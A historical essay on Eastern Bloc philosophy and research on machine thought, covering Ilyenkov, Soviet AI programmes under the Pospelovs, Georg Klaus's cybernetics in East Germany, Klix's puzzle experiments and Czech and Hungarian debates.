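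The "Cosmology" also considers whether anything could surpass people. Ilyenkov denies that matter can take a form more highly organised than the thinking brain, because he argues that allowing this would make philosophy impossible. This is a poor reason, since such a form could exist even if philosophy were then impossible.

In the "Cosmology", Ilyenkov attributes thinking to the brain, whereas by 1966 he held that a brain on its own could no more think than a telegraph pole could. The two texts are closer than this contrast suggests. Thought already depends on how people live together in the "Cosmology", since people can carry out their task only after they have established truly human conditions of life on Earth, by which Ilyenkov meant communism. One can also hold both that matter as a whole always includes thought and that thought exists only in societies. The texts differ more over whether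 human thought could have a rival. The "Cosmology" rules out a higher form of mind from the start, while the later text allows, if only for the sake of argument, a machine civilisation that could compete with ours. Spivakov notes that the devices in the satire repeat the plot of the "Cosmology" on a small scale by deciding together to destroy themselves. The devices do this to be rid of contradiction, however, while humanity does it so that thought can begin again.

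### The letter to the Central Committee

Ilyenkov objected to the influence of cybernetics on philosophy, not to computers themselves. He knew cybernetics from the inside as a member of Berg's Council. In 1964 he resigned as an editor of the *Philosophical Encyclopaedia* because formal logic was crowding out dialectics. Probably in late 1967, he wrote a letter to the Party's Central Committee, "On the State of Philosophy". Nobody knows whether he sent it, and only a transcription survives.

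In the letter, Ilyenkov complains that philosophers had become amateur commentators on other people's sciences. Formal logic and cybernetics were displacing the study of thought, and proponents of cybernetics were presenting it as a universal science that treated society as one more system to regulate. Ilyenkov had a personal stake, since his own speciality was losing ground. He was not yet an outcast, though. He had won a prize for his philosophical work in 1965, and in 1968 he defended a second dissertation and argued with David Dubrovsky about the brain in *Voprosy filosofii*.

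Ilyenkov's position worsened in 1974, when Boris Ukraintsev, an engineer who had held Party posts, took over the Institute of Philosophy and set up a section there on the philosophical problems of cybernetics. Ilyenkov responded in 1978 with another satire. Its narrator, a doctor of any science you like, founds a new discipline by combining cinema with dog breeding, because the Russian words for the two begin the same way. Chukhrov identifies two of the characters as Ukraintsev and Glushkov under distorted names.

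### Culture as a model for machines

Yuri Lotman, a literary scholar at Tartu in Soviet Estonia, also began from culture but drew a more hopeful conclusion for engineers. In 1977 he proposed that culture is a collective intellect and that designers of artificial intelligence should study it as a working example. He developed the idea in "Brain – Text – Culture – Artificial Intelligence", arguing that a device with a single language can only transform messages by rule. To produce a new message, it needs at least two parts that work in different languages and cannot translate each other exactly. He believed the two halves of the brain work this way, as do poetry and science within a culture. Lotman thus treated much the same lack that Ilyenkov had identified in a lone machine as a requirement for designers to meet.

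Recent readers of Ilyenkov disagree about how firmly he ruled out thinking machines. Chukhrov uses his work to argue against contemporary philosophers such as Reza Negarestani, who holds that a computer could in principle carry out every function of human thought. In her reading, people think because they are weak. They cannot survive with their bodies alone, so they depend on one another, and they know that they will die. A machine has no such need, which brings Ilyenkov close to Andryushchenko, who thought that nothing could have a mind unless it had something to lose.

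Spivakov finds that reading slightly inaccurate. He argues that Ilyenkov did not treat human imperfections such as mortality as the source of thought. In Spivakov's view, Ilyenkov's criticism amounts to a subtler functional definition of thinking, in which the thinking system is larger than the brain and keeps rebuilding itself. The 1966 paper supports Spivakov, because if a machine civilisation would think, then neither death nor a human body is strictly necessary for thought.

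Veniamin Pushkin and Arkady Ursul, two Soviet defenders of cybernetics, similarly argued in a 1979 book that if society forms consciousness, then a system that models society can model consciousness. Ilyenkov died in March 1979 and left no reply, but Chukhrov answers on his behalf that they still took the brain to be the source of thought. They may have assumed this, but their argument does not depend on it.

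## The view that prevailed in Soviet AI research: computers as tools

In 1962 Aksel Berg, head of the Academy's Council on Cybernetics, wrote that "machines do not think and never will". A commentary on Kolmogorov's letter to Berg, which Pospelov and Fet had published, contrasts this with Kolmogorov's claim that people could in principle make thinking beings. According to the commentary, *The Possible and the Impossible in Cybernetics* opens with Kolmogorov's theses and closes with Berg's article "Cybernetics in the Service of Communism".

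The people who organised Soviet research on artificial intelligence in the 1970s and 1980s sided with Berg. In *The Soviet scientific programme on AI*, Kirtchik (2023) uses the Academy's archives to show how they built up the field without taking its name literally. She finds that critics and supporters of cybernetics had largely come to agree that a computer is a tool for a thinking person.

### Reasons for denying that machines think

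According to Kirtchik, Soviet authors repeated two arguments in many books and articles. The first was that machines do not create, because calculation is mechanical and a computer that seems to invent something is only reproducing existing patterns. The second, the social argument, was that people get their ability to think from one another and not from brain chemistry. Ilyenkov had his own version, but Marxists much more orthodox than he was used the argument too. In his 1961 story "The Game", the engineer and writer Anatoly Dneprov also denied that machines think.

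Berg's reason in 1962 differed from both of these. He located thought in the brain's nerve cells, whereas Ilyenkov denied that a brain could think by itself. The two men agreed about machines despite disagreeing about how people think, so the consensus was more about the conclusion than the reasons for it.

The argument from creativity is also hard to test, because when a machine produces an original result that seems to refute it, a defender can always credit the programmer. In his 1954 lecture, Lyapunov did this for a program that controls the lifts in a tall building and for a still hypothetical program that would prove theorems in plane geometry.

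### A council for something that did not exist

Germogen Pospelov, a retired air force general and specialist in automatic control, did the most to win the field official recognition. In 1973 the Academy set up a Scientific Council on Artificial Intelligence within its Committee on Systems Analysis, and in 1974 it added a section on AI to Berg's Council. Pospelov headed both, and Glushkov was a member. Researchers scattered across computing centres and institutes could now plan projects together and attend a regular open seminar in Moscow.

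They needed the protection. Dmitri Pospelov (no relation to Germogen), the field's leading theorist and co-editor of Pospelov and Fet, recalls that some philosophers, mathematicians and physicists had treated cybernetics as a refuge for weak specialists with "lightweight" results, and that AI met the same reception.

The Fourth International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence took place in Tbilisi, the capital of Soviet Georgia, in September 1975. It drew 220 foreign scientists, more than a hundred of them from the United States. Berg, who had said that machines would never think, sat on its international committee with John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two of the founders of American AI. A Soviet participant reported that the American papers were narrow, practical and short of theory, "but effective". Cooperation slowed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the exile of the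 physicist Andrei Sakharov.

The field remained small. In 1975 the Soviet Union had 30 to 35 specialists capable of leading an AI project, and in 1986 Germogen Pospelov estimated that 250 people worked on AI. The first figure counts only potential project leaders, so the two do not show how fast the field grew. The United States probably had several thousand people in the field by 1986. Pospelov linked the weakness of Soviet AI to the country's growing lag in computers and software.

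He gave the 1986 figure in a report asking the Academy for a separate council on AI. He told his colleagues that AI "in the literal sense of the word" did not exist and never would. The Academy approved the council, and its creation in 1987 moved AI from cybernetics to the division responsible for computing. A Soviet Association for Artificial Intelligence followed in 1989, with Dmitri Pospelov as its president.

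Germogen Pospelov had explained what he meant in a 1985 book that he wrote with two colleagues. He wrote that computers can produce the same results as human creative work because people have put their own knowledge and intellect into them, and that the machine has no intellect of its own. A chess tournament with a computer is therefore really a tournament between the people who wrote the chess programs.

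Pospelov accepted that a machine could match the results of human creative work and denied only that the intellect behind them belonged to the machine. This concedes much to Kolmogorov, who had proposed judging a system by what it does. Pospelov's denial is also awkward to combine with the social argument, which holds that people, too, get their ability to think from others. If intellect received from other people is not one's own, then people have no intellect of their own either. Ilyenkov could reply that a child makes this ability its own by taking part in human life, but Pospelov did not include that step in his remark about programmers.

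### How situational management worked

Dmitri Pospelov (1932–2019) developed the programme's best-known theory, *situatsionnoe upravlenie*, from the mid-1960s. The name is usually translated as "situational management", although *upravlenie* also means "control". He designed the theory for systems that ordinary control theory could not handle, such as seaports, cities and ecosystems. An engineer can regulate a steam engine because its speed is a single number and everyone knows what it should be. A system like a seaport is often unique, and nobody can state its purpose formally, so there is no quantity to maximise. Some of its parts are also people, who make their own decisions.

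Pospelov took one idea for managing such systems from the mathematician Mikhail Tsetlin, who studied how simple automata could learn to act together. Tsetlin and his colleagues thought local coordination among the parts often worked better than commands from a centre. Pospelov and Viktor Varshavsky later wrote a popular book on the subject, *The Orchestra Plays without a Conductor* (1984).

He took another idea from psychology. People do manage ports and railways, and the psychologist Veniamin Pushkin had studied how railway dispatchers think. In *Thinking and Automata* (1972), Pushkin and Pospelov criticised the General Problem Solver, a program by the Americans Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. They called its approach the "maze model" because the program chooses the best of several given paths at each step. They objected that nobody supplies the paths in advance in practical work. They proposed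 a machine called a giromat, a name from Stanisław Lem's novel *The Magellanic Cloud*. It would first build a model of its surroundings in its memory and then construct the maze itself.

Pospelov wanted this inner model to consist of signs with meanings, much like a language, so he called it a semiotic model. It could describe a distance as "very far", "quite far", "neither far nor close" or "very close" instead of giving it in metres. He also worked out rules for reasoning with such words. He called these rules pseudo-physical logics because they follow people's everyday ideas of space, time and cause instead of the laws of physics. As he developed this work, he exchanged ideas with Lotfi Zadeh, an American born in Soviet Azerbaijan who worked on the mathematics of approximate reasoning.

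Suppose, for example, that a ship carrying fruit is very close to port, the only berth with cold storage is occupied, and the ship in that berth will leave soon. A machine could use these three statements and a rule that fruit needs cold storage to advise the fruit ship to wait. It would not need an equation for the whole port or a numerical measure of the port's success. If the departing ship broke down, the description would change, and the advice would change with it.

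Describing how people usually behave was harder. Pospelov turned to literary scholars for typical characters and sequences of events. One of them, Vladimir Propp, had broken Russian fairy tales down into a small set of roles and actions. Pospelov came to call his whole programme "applied semiotics".

The method suited the view that computers are tools. The knowledge in the machine came from people who did the work, in words close to their own, so a manager could in principle read and correct it. Nobody could do that with the arithmetic behind one of Glushkov's economic plans. In the 1980s Germogen Pospelov began a project called Granite, which, like Glushkov's OGAS, was meant to help plan the economy. It would have joined the separate management systems of Soviet industry into one network and let officials work with written descriptions as well as figures.

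The Soviet researchers denied that machines think, yet they wanted AI to follow human thinking more closely than many American programs did. They classed Kaissa, a Soviet chess program that had won a world championship, as operations research because it did not choose moves as people do. They also kept AI separate from statistical learning, in which a program finds patterns in many examples. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who later became famous for their theory of such learning, did not belong to the Academy's AI bodies. In hindsight, this separation held Soviet AI back, since today's language models learn from examples without specialists having to write out their knowledge. Situational management led to some applications or trials in management, industry and medical diagnosis, but Kirtchik considers the Soviet programme much more speculative than American AI.

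### Marxism, management or metaphor

Kirtchik explains the Soviet position partly by Marxism, including unorthodox versions such as Ilyenkov's, and partly by the importance of control theory and the troubles of a centrally managed economy. She argues that American researchers often modelled one person making a rational choice, whereas Soviet researchers concentrated on coordinating large organisations. In a later conference abstract, *Les vues soviétiques de l'intelligence artificielle* (Soviet Views of Artificial Intelligence), Kirtchik (2025) again attributes both the reluctance to say that machines think and the focus on control to Marxism and communist ideas of government.

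Slava Gerovitch had proposed a cultural explanation in a 2011 essay, "Artificial Intelligence with a National Face". According to his web page *history of cybernetics*, he argues that American and Soviet researchers both looked for universal laws of thought but generalised from patterns of decision-making in their own societies. Kirtchik describes the essay as connecting American AI with an idea of freedom as choice, and Soviet AI with a high regard for creativity and contempt for freedom of choice. She replies that Soviet authors contrasted creativity with mechanical activity, not with freedom of choice.

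The arguments about machines support her on this point, because they regularly contrast creative work with calculation. But Gerovitch's explanation fits the dispute over the maze model well. Newell and Simon's program chooses among options, while the giromat has to create them, and a planner's need for better management does not by itself explain that difference.

Neither explanation easily accounts for the orchestra without a conductor. If researchers copied the decision-making of their society, one would expect their models to have a strong centre. Kirtchik can explain the exception more easily, as a response to the failures of central management. But her appeal to Marxism is weaker, because Kolmogorov and the critics of Andryushchenko used the same philosophy to defend the possibility of thinking machines. The needs of management explain why Soviet researchers studied ports and factories,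 but managers had no obvious reason to care whether a useful machine could think.

People outside the Soviet Union also denied that computers can think, as John Searle did in 1980. But it was unusual for the leaders of an AI programme to adopt this position as their own. Their need for official approval may explain this better than philosophy or culture does.

### A conviction that was also useful

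The denial had been useful from the start. Berg's 1959 report on cybernetics, which a naval journal published with small changes, called for a Soviet school that would avoid both the "animation of the machine", which the report blamed on bourgeois science, and the failure of people at home to see what cybernetics could do. Cyberneticians seem to have given up talk of living machines in exchange for support for their research. Glushkov and Igor Poletaev, who helped prepare the report, were both much more willing than Berg to compare machines with living things. Germogen Pospelov's denial in 1986 was useful in the same way, because it removed an easy objection to the council he was requesting.

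However, by then researchers did not have to deny that machines could think. In a popular magazine, Kolmogorov had argued that they could, and Glushkov had told an interviewer that a person's self might move into a computer. Dmitri Pospelov was more cautious, saying in a 1976 newspaper interview that no program could yet imitate human intelligence, which he thought could not be reduced to logic or calculation. In a technical book, where he had no council to win over, he also repeated his denial that machines could think.

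The denial also affected the research. In his Moscow dissertation on AI research programmes, Gerovitch (1991) argued that the debate over whether machines can think strongly influences which problems researchers choose, which methods they use and how they judge results. He was writing mainly about American AI, but the Soviet decision to exclude Kaissa fits his argument. People who had merely adopted a safe phrase would have had little reason to disown a world champion. The tool view was probably a compromise for some of its supporters and a sincere belief for others.

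The argument that computers were only tools was weaker than the agreement around it suggests. It did not show that machines would fail at any particular task, and Germogen Pospelov expected them to match the results of creative work. It also did little to settle who would be in charge. In 1987 Gury Marchuk, the president of the Academy, described AI as flexible "automatic decision making" in keeping with common sense. Kirtchik notes that such a machine would take control when a situation became too complex for people. A port manager who needed the machine for that reason would struggle to tell when to overrule it, even if everyone agreed that it was only a tool.

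## East Germany: Georg Klaus and his critics

Soviet researchers won support for artificial intelligence partly by denying that machines think. In East Germany, the communist philosopher and logician Georg Klaus (1912–1974) went further and argued that cybernetics confirmed dialectical materialism. The ruling Socialist Unity Party (SED) agreed with him for most of the 1960s. Klaus also held that robots could not think dialectically, though his own philosophy made this hard to defend.

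### How Klaus won over the party

East Germany began by copying the Soviet campaign. In *Programmer un pays* (Programming a Country), the historian Jérôme Segal (2009) found the first trace of cybernetics there in 1952, when the magazine *Neue Welt* translated one of Iaroshevskii's attacks a month after it came out in Russian. In 1955 Klaus got the journal *Forum* to print Kolman's defence of the field. A translation of "Whom Does Cybernetics Serve?" still appeared in 1956, after the Soviet line had changed.

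Klaus's past made him hard to attack. He was studying mathematics at Erlangen and leading the communists of northern Bavaria when the Nazis arrested him in 1933. According to Baker's *Red Helmsman* (2011), he spent five years in custody, including two in the Dachau concentration camp, and later fought on the Eastern Front as a conscript. In captivity he kept his mind active by playing chess without a board. Segal thinks this drew him to formal logic, another subject that Marxists had dismissed as bourgeois. In 1953 he became professor of logic at Humboldt University in East Berlin.

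Klaus was not a dissident, and he attacked the best-known one, the chemist Robert Havemann, in the party press, but he disliked argument by quotation. In 1964 he wrote that the Marxist classics were "no Church Fathers" and had said nothing about cybernetics, so philosophers would have to work it out for themselves. In *»Die marxistischen Klassiker sind keine Kirchenväter«* (2013), his former student Franz recalls him leading the philosophy students to Hegel's grave in November 1956, on the 125th anniversary of Hegel's death.

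Klaus could also be tactful. In his 1958 article in *Einheit*, the SED's theoretical journal, he wrote about Marx and the Soviet Union for seven pages before mentioning cybernetics, which he then raised in connection with whether a machine can "think". He compared the American ENIAC, at 250 multiplications a second, with a Swedish machine at 3,000 and Moscow's BESM at 8,000. He also reminded readers that Sputnik would have been impossible without computers.

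### Why feedback seemed to confirm dialectics

The party's publishing house published Klaus's *Kybernetik in philosophischer Sicht* (Cybernetics from a Philosophical Point of View) in August 1961, and philosophers in Hungary also discussed it. Klaus divided cybernetics into the theories of regulation, systems, information and games, and matched its concepts to those of dialectics. He held that a control loop corresponded to a dialectical unity, and feedback to the dialectical relation between cause and effect.

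Klaus's favourite example was Marx's account of prices. When the price of cloth rises above its value, weaving becomes unusually profitable and capital flows in. Output grows and the price falls. Once the price drops below the value, capital leaves, output shrinks and the price recovers. This keeps the price near the value, much as a thermostat keeps a room near a set temperature. Klaus had concluded in 1960 that Marx was "the first cyberneticist", the kind of remark Kolman complained about.

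A thermostat keeps a room's temperature steady, whereas dialectics is supposed to explain how one kind of thing turns into another. Klaus answered this difficulty with the theory of unstable systems. According to the dictionary of cybernetics that he edited, a contradiction makes a system swing more and more widely until it passes the limits of its stability and loses its old quality.

To illustrate Klaus's idea, suppose a price is 8 marks too high, and each correction reverses the error and halves it. The errors are then 8, −4, 2, −1, and the price settles. If each correction instead overshoots by half, the errors are 8, −12, 18, −27, and the swings grow until the system breaks down. The behaviour changes from one kind to the other at a single correction strength, where each error is as large as the last. Klaus had thus found a respectable mathematical example of quantity passing into quality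 in the strength of a system's feedback, whereas Kolmogorov had looked for one in the number of its elements.

Klaus then proposed, expressly as a hypothesis, that all dialectical contradictions can be modelled mathematically. In *Georg Klaus, die Dialektik, die Mathematik und das lösbare Problem disziplinärer Philosophie*, his student and collaborator Thiel (2003) regards this as the central idea in Klaus's work.

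None of this confirms dialectics, however. Klaus drew a second loop for the "iron law of wages" of the nineteenth-century socialist Ferdinand Lassalle. Under this law, higher wages lead workers to have more children, the supply of labour grows and wages fall again. Klaus rejected Lassalle's law and accepted Marx's, but both can be drawn as loops, so he could not use the diagram to determine which theory was true. He also suggested that Western cyberneticists were developing dialectical materialism without knowing it. If so, it is hard to see how any of their findings could have counted as evidence against it.

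Klaus dealt more neatly with Wiener's remark that information is neither matter nor energy. He treated information as a third aspect of matter, beside substance and energy, and described it as a property of properties. Ink marks on a page have shapes, for instance, and the arrangement of those shapes carries the message. On this view, no separate realm of information is needed, and engineers can keep using the Western formulas unchanged.

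### What robots could not do

In October 1960 Klaus published an article on control loops and organisms in the party newspaper, *Neues Deutschland*. He praised the new science in a section headed "Confirmation of dialectical materialism" and, later on the same page, set a limit on machines in a section headed "Robots cannot think dialectically".

Klaus derived the limit of machines from how computers use signs. Some signs have a content that a person grasps, such as a sentence in a physics book. Others only specify the next step, such as the rule for carrying a digit in addition. A computer works only with the second kind, so people must translate a theory into instructions before a computer can use it. Franz remembers that this translation fascinated Klaus. A machine could therefore outdo its builder at any task that people had translated, as the multiplication speeds already showed, but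 people still had to understand the theory and translate it.

Klaus also contrasted schematic thinking, which he linked to following an algorithm, with creative thinking, which he linked to trial and error. But trial and error is one of the easiest methods to give a machine. Ross Ashby, whom East German scientists read eagerly, had built a device called the homeostat that tried new settings at random until it became stable. Klaus took a broad view of what could learn, and described even the Communist Party as a learning system. His distinction between schematic and creative thinking therefore did not separate machines from people.

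Game theory raises the same problem. Klaus thought it could model the class struggle, and he published a book on its philosophy in 1968. The theory applies to any player that can choose between moves and prefers some outcomes to others, so it covers both chess programs and chess masters.

Klaus's mathematical hypothesis makes the limit even harder to defend. If every dialectical contradiction has a mathematical model, a computer can in principle calculate with all of them. Klaus could reply that calculating with a model of a contradiction is different from thinking it through, but this is the old claim that a model of thinking does not think, and he would need a separate argument for it. He could also reply that the hard part is finding the model. That describes the programs of 1961 well, but today's language models can apply a theory written in ordinary prose to a new case without anyone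 translating it for them.

### The critics

Hermann Ley, a philosopher and a personal enemy of Klaus, attacked him from the orthodox side. In *Dämon Technik?* (The Demon Technology?, 1961) he called technical information Wiener's "fetish". He argued that classes and property relations are material and change through production and class struggle, not through the exchange of information. Klaus partly agreed. He accepted that science serves the ruling class of its day and concluded that socialist countries needed their own cybernetics. This reply was good tactics, but it did not answer Ley's argument about what causes historical change.

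Another opponent argued that mathematics was a model of undialectical thinking because it rests on set theory, in which an object either belongs to a set or does not. Thiel replies that the critic had quoted page one of a textbook, and that anyone who wants to know what mathematics can express should look at calculus, which describes continuous change. He also cites the later theory of fuzzy sets, in which an object can belong to a set to some degree. Calculus is the better answer, since it already existed when the critic made the argument and Klaus's growing swings come from that kind of mathematics.

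The most dangerous charge was that Klaus was replacing Marxism with cybernetics. He called cybernetics an "auxiliary science" of Marxism, and in 1970 he returned to the price diagram to explain that it makes Marx's theory easier to see, but the theory itself comes from political economy. He was right about the diagram, which shows a price returning to a value but not that labour determines the value. But Baker points out that Klaus also drew all of society, including its cultural life, as one control system. Readers of that larger diagram might well have wondered what was left for Marxism to explain.

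Some scientists worried more narrowly about applying cybernetics to living things. The biologist Jacob Segal wanted to confine it to technology and warned in 1958 that anyone who extended it to living things had to be extremely careful. By 1962 he was disputing almost every point the cyberneticists made about biology.

Klaus Fuchs-Kittowski, a philosopher who worked on biology and computing, thought that people are not automata and must stay at the centre of any system that uses computers. He reviewed Georg Klaus's 1961 book for the country's main philosophical journal under the title "A Contribution to Overcoming Dogmatism in Philosophy". He found Klaus himself dogmatic in his presentation of cybernetics and also criticised the party's social scientists. The journal did not print the review. Segal explains that Klaus's reputation as a camp survivor and winner of the national science prize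 protected him from open attack.

In *Against the Mind of a Mindless Age, the Power of Computers*, a late essay on the moral responsibility of computer scientists, Fuchs-Kittowski rejects the assumption that machines can or should replace people. Whether machines can do what people do depends on biology and engineering, and each new machine may change the answer. But replacing people is also a moral question, and someone could consistently oppose it even if a machine did the work better. Andryushchenko had argued only about what machines could be, so a successful machine would have refuted her, but it would not refute Fuchs-Kittowski's moral objection.

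### People and a computer solve the same puzzle

The psychologist Friedhart Klix and his group at Humboldt University tested the comparison between people and machines in experiments. Their best-known experiment, which Liggieri describes in detail in *Mit Computern spielen* (Playing with Computers), used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. Discs of different sizes lie in a pile on the first of three fields, with the largest at the bottom. The player must rebuild the pile on the third field, moving one disc at a time and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, so four discs need 15.

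In 1968 students played against a ZRA 1, the first computer that East German industry produced in series. Klix did not want to build a champion. He wanted to program the computer to play as people do, so that any difference would show what his account of human thinking had left out. He gave it three strategies:

1. **Trial and error.** The program scored a move as good if it clearly led closer to the goal and as bad if it did not.
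2. **A preference for order.** Klix believed that people shy away from chaos. He gave each arrangement of the discs a score for tidiness, and the computer chose the tidiest position it could reach. It favoured closed piles and avoided positions with discs on all three fields.
3. **Planning ahead.** The computer could examine every possible move for a short distance, or only the likeliest moves for a longer one.

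The students still behaved differently. At first they preferred moves that took them far from the starting position, and after seven moves at most they were stuck. Then they reasoned backwards from the goal. The largest disc can move to the third field only when all the others are on the second. To get them there, the player must first move the second-largest disc, which means putting every smaller disc on the third field. Finding this intermediate goal spared the students much of the random searching.

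The preference for order also conflicts with solving the puzzle. With three or more discs, the second-smallest cannot move at all without leaving discs on all three fields, so a player who always refused to do this would never finish.

Klix inferred that people were using further strategies, probably connected with emotion and the motivation to find a solution. The mismatch showed that his program lacked something, but not that the missing part was emotional. A machine could also use the students' final method, since a programmer can write the backward reasoning in a few lines. The computer lacked a way to detect that its approach had failed and replace it. Klix concluded that he would have to program this kind of relearning as well.

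Klix's students had done on a small scale what Ilyenkov called rebuilding a scheme of operations. Ilyenkov thought a program could not really think because it could not do this, while Klix treated it as the next thing to program. One puzzle could not settle the question, but Klix's approach at least offered a way to test it.

He was a materialist who expected simple laws behind mental processes, but he saw limits in the machines of his day. He thought that learning by association, which a perceptron could imitate, did not explain how people find their way out of dead ends. He also held that information has meaning only for a subject who gives it meaning. He had already warned psychologists in 1956 that borrowing terms from physiology can make a description look like an explanation.

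### Ulbricht's favourite science

Walter Ulbricht, the head of the SED, told the party congress of January 1963 that cybernetics deserved special support. He was launching the New Economic System, a reform meant to make state enterprises more flexible, and by 1964 he was speaking of "a certain self-regulation" in the economy. The playwright Heiner Müller later called cybernetics a substitute religion for party officials. One group of young planners nicknamed its computer "the functionary guillotine", which gave officials reason to be nervous.

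Klaus shared the enthusiasm, and in 1965 he and Gerda Schnauß applied the sampling theorem, a result from telecommunications, to factory management. According to the theorem, one must measure a signal more than twice in each cycle of its fastest component to capture it. If a factory's output never fluctuates faster than once in four weeks, a director who checks it slightly more often than every two weeks will miss nothing, and further checks are unnecessary. The mathematics is sound, but a machine breakdown can change output faster than that.

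Cybernetic practice lagged far behind theory. In an interview in *Rainer Thiel und die Kybernetik* (2020), Thiel recalls lecturing to two hundred professors of economics, who told him they could now put their data into a computer and let it do the work. Economists drew diagrams full of loops without marking whether the feedback was positive or negative, so nobody could tell whether the system would settle or run out of control. Sceptics called this "box-painting". Hundreds of young people trained in cybernetics through exchanges with the Soviet Union but found no use for their training when they came home.

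### Why the party turned away

The turn came in April 1969, when party leaders at a Central Committee meeting criticised an article by Heinz Liebscher, another of Klaus's students. The editor who had printed it immediately lost his post. The next day Kurt Hager, the SED's chief ideologist, attacked Liebscher in *Neues Deutschland*. Erich Honecker replaced Ulbricht in 1971 and abandoned the New Economic System. Segal quotes Honecker as calling cybernetics and systems research "pseudo-sciences", but the text Segal cites is a milder article by Hager. Hager grants that cybernetics matters but objects to its replacing Marxist theory. He writes that if the language of one science became the language of the party, the party would cease to be Marxist-Leninist.

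That sentence combines a philosophical reason with a political one. The philosophical reason was real, since dialectical materialism and cybernetics were both presented as accounts of nature and society as a whole. Haufe (1980), in *Dialektik und Kybernetik in der DDR*, adds that the two were different kinds of rationality. Cyberneticists judge a system by whether it works, largely regardless of its goals, so a party that justified itself in cybernetic terms would have to show results.

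But Ley had made much the same philosophical objection in 1961, and it had no effect on policy while Ulbricht favoured the field. By 1969 the political situation had changed. Klaus's learning party would have had to respond to signals from below, and this implicitly questioned its right to lead. In 1966 the leadership had asked Liebscher how to reorganise the party's information system, and Hager and Honecker reprimanded him for his answer. Such ideas looked much more dangerous after the Prague Spring of 1968, when Czechoslovak communists tried to liberalise their system and Soviet-led troops stopped them. The physicist Heinz Barwich had predicted in 1965 that by making cybernetics possible the communist state was forging a weapon against its own ruling class (quoted in Csizmas 1971, *Cybernetics — Marxism — Jurisprudence*).

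Disappointment also played a part, because the SED had expected cybernetics to rescue the economy and then blamed it when the economy did poorly. The participants' memories should be treated with some caution. Segal notes that the cyberneticists he interviewed in the 1990s liked to present themselves as lifelong critics of the party, which was a comfortable claim to make by then.

The question of whether machines can think played little part in the criticism of Klaus, and the party largely left research on minds and machines alone. Klaus kept publishing until his death, though he wrote a preface in 1973 that came close to self-criticism. Klix's group kept its methods but dropped "cybernetics" from its name in 1972. Klix had edited *Cybernetic Analyses of Mental Processes* in 1968, and in 1974 he co-edited *Psychological Analyses of Mental Processes*.

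## Czechoslovak and Hungarian philosophers on machine thought

Philosophers in Czechoslovakia and Hungary drew largely on Soviet books and articles, many of them in translation, when they argued about thinking machines. In Czechoslovakia, Ladislav Tondl asked what the question "Can machines think?" means. In Hungary, three contributors to *Magyar Filozófiai Szemle* (Hungarian Philosophical Review) discussed what machines could never do. The first set a firm limit on machines' abilities in 1961, but had abandoned most of it by 1978.

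### Kolman between Moscow and Prague

Ernest (in Czech, Arnošt) Kolman was one link between the Soviet and Czech discussions. His 1955 defence of cybernetics came out in Czech within a year, and in 1961 he wrote the preface to the Czech edition of a book by Ross Ashby. Jiří Kopřiva (1962) drew on that preface in *Automaty a mozek* (Automata and the Brain) to explain why machines can imitate some mental work. He argued that higher forms of motion of matter contain the lower ones, so a physical device can reproduce part of what happens in a brain.

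Kopřiva did not think this made the device a thinker. He argued that people reason with meanings rather than by swapping one formula for another, and that human thought keeps developing, so no fixed set of rules could cover it. He mocked Turing for settling a problem by choosing a definition, and wrote that one could abolish the class struggle the same way by calling both capitalists and workers "producers". He blamed talk of machines enslaving humanity on the sensational Western press and the capitalist rulers who encouraged it.

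Most of the article surveys other scientists' findings, including how nerves carry numbers. A nerve signals high blood pressure by firing about 125 times a second, and lower pressure by firing about 71 times. Losing one pulse only changes 125 to 124, whereas a computer that stores 125 as the binary number 1111101 is left with 61 if it loses the first digit. The nerve's method is less vulnerable to large errors but needs far more parts, and Kopřiva estimated that the nervous system had about a million times as many parts as a computer of the day.

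### Tondl takes the question apart

Tondl read Kolmogorov's lecture in a Czech translation, printed as an appendix to *Machine and Thought*, a book by the Soviet authors Rovensky, Uyomov and Uyomova. In his 1963 article, he wrote that questions of the form "Can machines …?" are very suggestive but cause confusion until the person asking adds some details. That person has to specify whether the question concerns machines built on known principles or any machine that engineers may ever devise, and whether the machine must perform as well as people do now or at some future level. They also have to specify whether only the result counts, or also the process and the material in which it takes place.

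Chess shows why these details matter. In 1963 no machine could play like a grandmaster. Later machines could if only the result counts, but they may still be unable to if they must also choose their moves as a grandmaster does.

Tondl rejected two ways of avoiding the question of whether machines can think. One was to claim that machines could not do something, rather than that they could not do it yet. Wiener took the other, treating the question as a matter of language and citing Humpty Dumpty, who made words mean whatever he liked. Tondl thought a precise version of the question could still guide research.

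Tondl credited Turing with turning the vague question of whether machines can think into the task of finding algorithms for thinking. But he objected that a person's being convinced that a machine thinks does not imply that it does. The objection is correct, and it counts against anyone who treats success in the imitation game as proof of thought, though less against Turing, who had proposed the game as a replacement for the question.

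Tondl then considered two practical objections. The first was that the cortex alone has about ten billion nerve cells, far more than any machine had parts. He saw no reason in principle why engineers could not approach that number. He took the second objection, reliability, more seriously. Reliability is the probability that a system will do its job for a given time, and the more parts a system has, the sooner one fails. If each part lasted three hundred years on average, a machine with ten billion parts would lose about one every second.

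Engineers were already studying how to build reliable systems from unreliable parts. One proposal was the "uneconomic robot", which would match nature's performance by using more elements than nature does. Tondl doubted that ten billion of the available components could model everything a brain does, and he noted that the brain handles a much wider range of tasks than a computer. But he considered this a difference of degree, because even the best-educated brain sometimes fails. He was right not to treat the gap as permanent, since a single modern processor can contain more than ten billion transistors and run for years.

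*Machine and Thought* had argued that nobody could model the whole brain because it has infinitely many properties. Tondl replied that every material object has infinitely many properties in this sense, but that only a finite number of them matter for any given set of functions.

Tondl also thought it misleading to compare the abilities of people and machines as if the two were separate. He argued that people have always depended on their tools and accumulated knowledge, so a new ability in a machine is also a new human ability. In the same year, Glushkov also counted machines as part of humanity's mind, but concluded that they could never be cleverer than humanity. Tondl did not draw that conclusion, and he readily granted that computers were already faster than people.

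Tondl thought it was harder to find out what people do than what computers do. Engineers know every elementary operation of a computer, whereas "thinking" seems clear only because everyone experiences it. Kolmogorov expected science to define will, thought and emotion exactly. Tondl suspected that scientists might have to abandon some of these words, as chemists abandoned phlogiston, the substance they once believed escaped from burning things. Other words might cover several quite different processes. If he was right, some questions about machines will have no answer even after all the missing details are known.

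### The first Hungarian limits

Szvetlana Benedikt (1961), in *A kibernetika néhány filozófiai problémájáról* (Some Philosophical Problems of Cybernetics), held that machines could replace and even strengthen single functions of the mind, but that none could replace or surpass a human being in every respect. She wrote that a computer could learn to run a smelting furnace by watching a skilled crew. She also cited Sobolev and Lyapunov's view that a computer watching several crews would find a better method than any of them used.

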